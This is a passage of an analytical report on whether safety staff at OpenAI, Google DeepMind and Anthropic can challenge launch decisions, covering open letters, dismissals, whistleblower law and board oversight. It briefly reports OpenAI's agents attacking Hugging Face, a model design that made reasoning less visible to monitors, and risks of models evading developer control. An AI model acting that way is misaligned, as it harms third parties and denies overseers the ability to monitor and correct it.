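OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line existed before the letter, and its first Raising Concerns Policy followed four months after it. The letter may have contributed to the policy, but so may public anger that spring over OpenAI's exit agreements. An internal hotline is much less than the signatories wanted, because warnings made through it don't reach the public.

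"Pacing the Frontier", the letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,224 signatories by the following day. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in his newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

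Mowshowitz thought the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. Both may be right. Because the wording was mild, people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could all sign it. The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for preparing the option of a slowdown, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would support using it.

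Support also varied between companies. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The share among researchers was probably higher, since many employees in sales or administration may have felt the letter didn't concern them.

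In the copy of the list saved that day, 267 of 1,134 signatories (24 percent) withheld their names, compared with 46 percent for the 2024 letter. They did so even though signing was presumably safer with the chief executive of Anthropic among the signatories.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not simply a protest against management. Chief scientists and co-founders can support a rule that binds every company more easily than a delay that burdens only their own. This makes the letter useful for lobbying a government, but less useful to an evaluator who wants two more weeks. Even if Washington granted the whole request, the evaluator would have no new power over a launch.

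Staff at Google DeepMind have protested mainly about how customers use the company's AI, rather than about launches. Time magazine reported that about 200 of them, roughly 5 percent, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They wanted leaders to investigate military use of DeepMind's technology, cut off military users and create a new governance body. By August, some signatories said they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. That April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union.

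Google had made that promise in 2018 after an earlier protest. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. According to Gizmodo, the head of its cloud business told staff at the time that the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that the protest influenced the decision, because an executive involved in the decision linked the two. The 2018 protest was about 20 times larger than the one in 2024, and military contracts were a much smaller part of Google's plans then. The case also shows that a concession won by protest can lapse when the company's interests change and the people who fought for it have moved on.

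### Influence on OpenAI's politics

Researchers may have more influence over their company's political positions than over its launches. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and criticise company strategy on X. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

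OpenAI explained the change differently. A spokesperson said the company welcomed its many internal debates, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly its capabilities were advancing. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. People close to the companies told Axios that executives expected some regulation anyway and wanted to influence it. All three explanations could be true, and employees who spent months arguing for a policy have an obvious reason to believe they brought it about.

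A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Critics of the researchers' influence have less reason to flatter them, so this is some evidence that they have it. But the administration had also seen OpenAI oppose some proposals and support others, and may have found it convenient to blame the staff. A White House official, by contrast, called the company an incredible partner.

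Even if staff did change these positions, Brockman and OpenAI gave up fairly little. Brockman could cancel a donation without delaying a product, and OpenAI could support an audit bill that would also apply to its competitors. A safety team that wants to postpone a major launch is asking the company to give up much more. Axios also noted a limit to OpenAI's tolerance, since the company had just dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

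### Does scarce talent give safety staff power?

Axios attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Companies competed so hard for the best people in 2025 that some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers.

A threat to resign carries more weight when losing the person would cost more. In the worked example at the start of the report, a safeguard would cost the leadership $20 million. Suppose that losing a leading researcher would cost $150 million in delayed work, while losing an evaluator would cost $2 million. Each would have a 20% chance of resigning if the leadership refused the safeguard, and would stay if it accepted. The expected loss from refusing is 0.2 × $150 million = $30 million for the researcher and 0.2 × $2 million = $0.4 million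 for the evaluator. The leadership would accept the safeguard to keep the researcher, but more than 50 evaluators would have to make the same threat to get the same result.

The threat also works only if the researcher's departure depends on the leadership's decision. If the researcher might leave anyway with probability 0.1, perhaps for a competitor's offer, then accepting the safeguard lowers the chance of a departure only from 0.2 to 0.1. That reduction is worth 15, less than the cost of the safeguard, so the leadership refuses. Someone who has already resigned can no longer make this threat. Leike, Coxon and Robinson could embarrass their former employers, but they could not offer to stay if the company changed course. If their departures created any bargaining power, it belonged to colleagues who might also leave.

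The departures of Leike and Sutskever also suggest that having scarce skills is not enough to give researchers leverage. Both were among the most sought-after researchers in the field, and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, yet the company let both leave in the same week and dissolved the team they had led. Perhaps it valued their skills highly but thought work on its next products could continue without them. Researchers who are essential to safety work have less leverage than those essential to the next model, unless the leadership thinks it needs the safety work to launch.

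Shortly before launch, evaluators know the most about what is wrong with a model, but a company can usually hire another evaluator or ask a colleague to finish the tests. Pretraining researchers are harder to replace, but may have no direct knowledge of the safety evidence. Evaluators probably have the most influence when they can persuade colleagues like these to support them. Evaluators may also be hard to replace in the last week before a launch, because that is too little time to learn a complicated set of tests.

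Shares can give staff a financial reason to oppose a delay. If a delay lowered the company's value by 4 percent, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000, even if nobody retaliated against them for supporting it. When most of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023, many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so a warning from inside could have cost his colleagues a lot of money.

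Vesting can also affect when people speak. Coxon said Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before their first shares vested. Someone who discovers a problem in the fifth month has a strong reason to wait, and the launch may happen before their shares vest.

Owning shares does not always make staff side with the leadership. A catastrophe could destroy the company, so an employee with most of their savings in it has good reason to worry. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the July letter, as did several of the company's co-founders, who presumably own far more of it than anyone on the testing teams. But the signatories were asking for tools that could slow every company at once. An employee who asks for a delay at one company can expect its competitors to use the time, which may lower the value of the employee's own shares.

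## What do staff risk by escalating, and what protects them?

Staff who own shares have a reason to oppose a delay even if nobody threatens them. A company can also dismiss an employee who escalates, withhold their shares, promote someone else, or sue them over confidential information. Several dismissals and one threat to shares have become public, but the companies and the employees usually disagree about why they happened. Stalled careers leave little evidence, because nobody announces a missed promotion and managers can usually give another reason for it.

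### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, Vox reported that month. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

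Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise.

OpenAI may never have needed to carry out the threat. Like the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid, the threat could influence people who never received it. Outsiders can't know how many people signed and kept quiet. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and think the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

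In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about other terms. They alleged that staff had needed OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities, The Washington Post reported. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Five senators then asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*. In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, they also asked whether OpenAI itself followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

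Former employees can now criticise OpenAI, but they still have to keep its secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. There is no well-known case of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic suing one of its safety staff over a warning. The possibility of a lawsuit probably still deters people, since the outcome would be uncertain and few can afford to go to court.

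### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research. By his account, he first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders. After a security incident, he sent it to some of the directors, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

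OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, and adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the employees' letter against the board in November 2023.

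OpenAI told The New York Times that July that Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI could have dismissed him for sharing the document and still have treated him more harshly because of the memo.

The formal warning matters more for escalation than the dismissal. If OpenAI warned him for writing to directors, it penalised an appeal to the board, whatever its reasons for dismissing him months later. His account is the only public evidence of the warning, but a dated letter from human resources would settle the question.

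After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm, and Kokotajlo now runs a research group that forecasts AI progress. But their careers are a poor guide to what would happen to an unknown evaluator, because both were already well known or soon became so.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the same week David Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety teams. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

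OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were originally accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

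According to The Free Press Journal's summary of The Wall Street Journal's account, that investigation began after a September article described a design in Astra that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. That suggests they wanted the chats to stay private, but it doesn't show what they discussed.

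OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to dissent to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI said it had fired them. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't removed the access when she asked.

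All three denied giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, they also denied being the source of the September article. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to continue working with outside evaluators. They also warned that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers'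 recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting off METR. That doesn't seem to have happened. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives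 reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the letter.

### Was it retaliation?

None of this proves that OpenAI dismissed the three because they dissented, and the company hasn't shown publicly that they leaked anything. It hasn't described the information it says they mishandled, though it may have legitimate reasons not to, such as their privacy or a possible lawsuit.

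The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules without having argued with the leadership. The dismissals would look like retaliation if an engineer who discussed model designs with a friend at another company got only a warning, and like ordinary enforcement if OpenAI dismissed that engineer too. Even if OpenAI enforced the rules evenly, they would affect safety staff more than most employees, because safety work involves talking to outsiders. Korbak had many more chances to tell METR something he shouldn't have than a colleague who never spoke to an evaluator.

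Another OpenAI case has the same gap. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a risky launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that colleagues who remain will take this as a warning.

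Google's best-known disputes began in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, objected to managers' instructions to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She had set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation, but she said it had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. An employee who gathers evidence for a complaint can easily break a confidentiality rule, which gives the company a separate reason for dismissal.

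There is no similarly documented case at Anthropic. Its noncompliance policy treats internal reports of Responsible Scaling Policy violations as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic was relying on.

### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report danger even when nobody has broken a law. The employee must work for a "frontier developer", a company that trains the very largest models, and be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model.

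An evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability probably qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and the designers who thought GPT-4o's manner was off probably would not have. The definition also leaves out contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualified.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Violations include ignoring the company's own published safety framework and making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

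The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
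- evade the control of its developer or user.

The employee can take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. This part of the Act doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists, so if the October researchers did tell Greenblatt about a dangerous model design, it would not have protected that disclosure, however serious the danger. It might still protect any of them who had reported the danger internally and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

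The Act also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person reporting every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about it. These deadlines make it harder to bury a complaint, but a launch may still happen before the next update or report, as it may with Anthropic's quarterly updates.

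An employee who sues has to show that protected activity was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden on the company helps with the problem of proof in the OpenAI cases. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees, but winning the case doesn't postpone the launch.

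### European protections

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, giving risk assessors enough independence, and telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they have reasonable grounds to believe. The code counts bad performance reviews and hostile treatment as retaliation, as well as dismissal. But because these practices are only examples of a healthy culture, a company could argue that it meets the commitment in other ways.

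The EU's Whistleblower Directive offers stronger protection. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. An employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. If a whistleblower is dismissed or otherwise harmed after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes public. The person must normally have tried the authorities first without getting proper action in time, or reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

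The directive protects reports of breaches. The AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their most capable models, so an evaluator who thinks the safeguards are inadequate could reasonably argue that the company is in breach. This broad duty gives staff more grounds to report a breach than a rule that only requires the company to follow its own framework. The directive would seem to offer little to someone who accepts that a launch is lawful but still objects to it.

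Irish and British law go further in one respect, because both can protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and all three companies have offices in Dublin. A tester in either city could therefore have legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco would lack for the same warning. In both countries, workers are safest telling their employer, and must meet stricter conditions to be protected if they tell the press.

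### US federal proposals

Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect staff who tell their company, regulators or Congress that the company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover contractors and former employees, and it doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress in August to strengthen the proposals before it, because ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks aren't illegal yet.

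Other bills could weaken staff's existing protection. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Either could remove SB 53's employee protections, depending on the exceptions in the final text.

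Even some groups pressing for tougher rules treat whistleblower protection as a secondary priority. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition's minimum demands included binding safety standards and independent audits. The letter listed whistleblower protection separately, among other measures that deserve attention.

### A worked example

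Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI's San Francisco office tests a new model for hacking ability. The model scores just below the High threshold, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a launch, and the chief executive approves it. The evaluator thinks the tests underestimate the model and that the launch is reckless, but everyone has followed the rules.

The evaluator's job probably makes them a covered employee under SB 53, but their protection also depends on the danger they fear. If they have evidence that the model could attack hospital networks almost entirely on its own, causing more than a billion dollars of damage, the danger plausibly counts as a catastrophic risk, and they don't need to show that OpenAI broke a rule. If criminals would instead direct the model step by step, the danger probably falls outside the Act's definition because people would be supervising the attack, even though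 the damage could be just as bad.

| What the evaluator does | If the model could attack on its own | If criminals would direct it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager or uses the internal channel | SB 53 protects the report | Only OpenAI's own policy applies |
| Writes to an independent director | SB 53 probably protects it, if a director counts as having authority over the evaluator | Only OpenAI's own policy applies |
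| Writes to the Attorney General or a federal authority | SB 53 protects the report | SB 53 offers no protection |
| Shows test results to METR without permission | SB 53 offers no protection | SB 53 offers no protection |
| Gives test results to a journalist | SB 53 offers no protection | SB 53 offers no protection |
| Resigns and criticises the launch without revealing secrets | The evaluator loses unvested shares but can speak | The same |

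OpenAI's policy accepts good-faith safety concerns that involve no breach. But OpenAI can change the policy, and would itself investigate any complaint made under it. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and it is unclear whether a court would enforce the policy.

California's general whistleblower law doesn't help in the second version either, because it covers only suspected violations of law. The immunity for disclosing trade secrets has the same limit. If OpenAI published a report that described the tests as more reassuring than they were, and the description was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have a violation to report. An evaluator who is considering going outside the company therefore has reason to check what it has told the public, as well as whether it followed its procedure.

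### Do staff know and trust their channels?

No public survey with a stated sample and method appears to have measured whether staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic know and trust their reporting channels. AIWI writes that many employees learn of their company's system too late, but gives no figures.

The closest figures are for people who reported financial misconduct. AIWI cites SEC data showing that 75 percent of whistleblowers in successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, and that people who had done so accounted for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. If both percentages applied to the same 100 people and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (about 25 percent) and one of the 25 who went straight to the SEC (4 percent).

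The true difference could be smaller or larger, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. One innocent explanation for it is that an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. Even so, the figures explain why the National Whistleblower Center advises caution with internal channels. Anonymity protects staff less at an AI company, where perhaps only five people have seen a particular test result.

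The EU code suggests anonymous surveys as one way for companies to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns. A company's own survey could still give misleading results. If half the staff trust the channel, but they respond at twice the rate of those who don't trust it, the results will show 67 percent trust. An outside organisation could reduce this problem by running the survey and publishing the response rate for each team. Companies could also publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how many of the people who gave their names still work there a year later.

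## Can anyone overrule commercial leadership when it overrules safety staff?

Even if an evaluator has full legal protection, the launch may still go ahead, because only someone with authority over the chief executive can stop it. Inside the companies, the board of directors has that authority, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) may have it too. Outside the companies, evaluators, auditors and governments have gained new roles since 2025.

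To overrule commercial leadership, any of these bodies needs the legal power to act and information that doesn't come only from the executives it might overrule. It must also be willing to accept the damage an override would do to the company. A record of acting would be the best evidence of that willingness, but most of these bodies are new and several work in private.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

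OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. The committee could delay a release "along with the full board", but it was unclear whether it could do so alone.

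A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out California's terms, which left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation. Delaware News (2025) describes the committee's powers under the settlement more clearly than the 2024 announcement did. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, so it can overrule a chief executive who has followed every step of the Preparedness Framework.

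When the corporation's directors decide safety and security issues, they must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. Lost profit therefore can't be a director's reason for voting against a safety delay. But the rule applies only once someone has decided that a dispute is about safety, and an executive could describe two more weeks of testing as a scheduling matter.

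Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch, says the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, but this is true only if the committee acts. The published rules don't require its approval, so a model goes out if the committee is told too little, can't agree or runs out of time.

The committee gets much of its information from the company's leadership, which briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also promised it regular contact with safety and security staff. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and see what it learns about safety decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, told O'Brien that he was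 cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. It is unclear whether it has. Without staff, the members, who also have other work, depend on whoever chooses what goes into the briefing.

Money could also make the committee reluctant to act. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the Foundation's 26 percent share of OpenAI at $130 billion. If a halted launch lowered OpenAI's value by 4 percent, the Foundation would lose $5.2 billion it could have spent on charity. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill said of their position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

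Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop a main method of training chatbots at OpenAI before he left in 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI could escape human control "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The committee will probably hear the case for a delay now that he is a member, but he has only one vote.

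There is no public case of the committee halting a launch. Kolter told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than the power to require delays. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. When Christiano joined the committee, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month without saying whether the committee was involved in the decision. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge his own committee that way.

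These powers may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file first, describes two special shares. The LTBT holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Outside investors split the remaining 49.9 percent, so they can't force a launch by outvoting the founders.

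*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees choose directors, but that the filing denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says instead that the Trust can stop company decisions. Both descriptions are partly right. A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models needs the trustees' consent, which they can refuse. To stop any other launch, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace those directors with people who would, and a dispute two weeks before a launch leaves little time for that.

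Anthropic's overseers can also request an external review, which would give them an assessment that management didn't write. There appears to be no public record of such a request. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure the company gets the necessary approvals before it proceeds, and what happens if management, the board and the Trust disagree. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required Anthropic to defer to the board over a dangerous model.

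Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, a rule that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents as protecting their independence. They elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. Four of the five seats are filled, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None is mainly known for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

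Expertise matters less if the trustees have good advice. Bernanke can recognise that an executive is avoiding a question about a hacking evaluation without understanding the evaluation himself, and he has made unpopular decisions with a lot of money at stake. But if safety staff and the chief executive give different accounts, trustees who can't judge the evidence have to decide whom to trust, and they might reasonably defer to the person they have known longer.

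The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). Narasimhan's industry routinely abandons products after bad trials. However, Daniela Amodei chairs the full board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic can put her on that committee because the Trust's control of the board exempts the company from Nasdaq's usual rule on independent nominating committees.

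A vacancy can leave the Trust's directors without a majority. In early October, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a launch and the other three to continue, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided the matter. Anthropic changed its charter for the listing, and it is unclear whether the new one keeps this rule.

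### How the Trust could lose its power

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, warned that the trust agreement, then secret, might leave the trustees without real power even if nobody had intended to weaken them. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. As late as October, loops still had to guess how investors would do this. The charter didn't let shareholders override the Trust, so the mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic later published the agreement with its listing documents, so outsiders can at least check its terms.

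Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters but no financial rights. They could vote with the founders, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 before their board gave way.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's employees would side with the trustees or the chief executive. They signed the July letter on pacing AI at about three times the rate of OpenAI's employees, so they might support trustees who stopped a dangerous launch. They might also feel that the trustees had attacked a chief executive they admired and put their savings at risk. The trustees would have to guess, and if they guessed wrong, they could lose both the dispute and the Trust's powers. That gives them a reason to save those powers for a crisis.

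Outside shareholders can do little to help. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement in court, investors must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. In a company worth well over a trillion dollars, that stake would probably cost tens of billions. The founders' voting share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, after which the Trust would be in a much stronger position. Until then, an override depends heavily on whether the founders accept it.

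Anthropic could probably afford to delay a launch by 90 days. Sharma suggests that boards ask for a forecast of what such a delay would cost before they approve a launch. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If most customers kept paying for existing models and the delay lost it only a tenth of a quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $1.7 billion, or 1.3 percent of its cash. The company has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so investors would worry more about slower growth than about the lost sales. But it would be hard to believe directors who said they refused a delay because Anthropic couldn't survive it.

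The listing may even make a delay easier to defend. Anthropic told investors that its safety assessments might lead it to postpone a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, so a shareholder who sued over a delay would have been warned before buying the shares. But a cautious director at Anthropic has a little less legal support than one at OpenAI, because Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, while OpenAI's must disregard shareholders' interests on safety questions.

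### Alphabet's board

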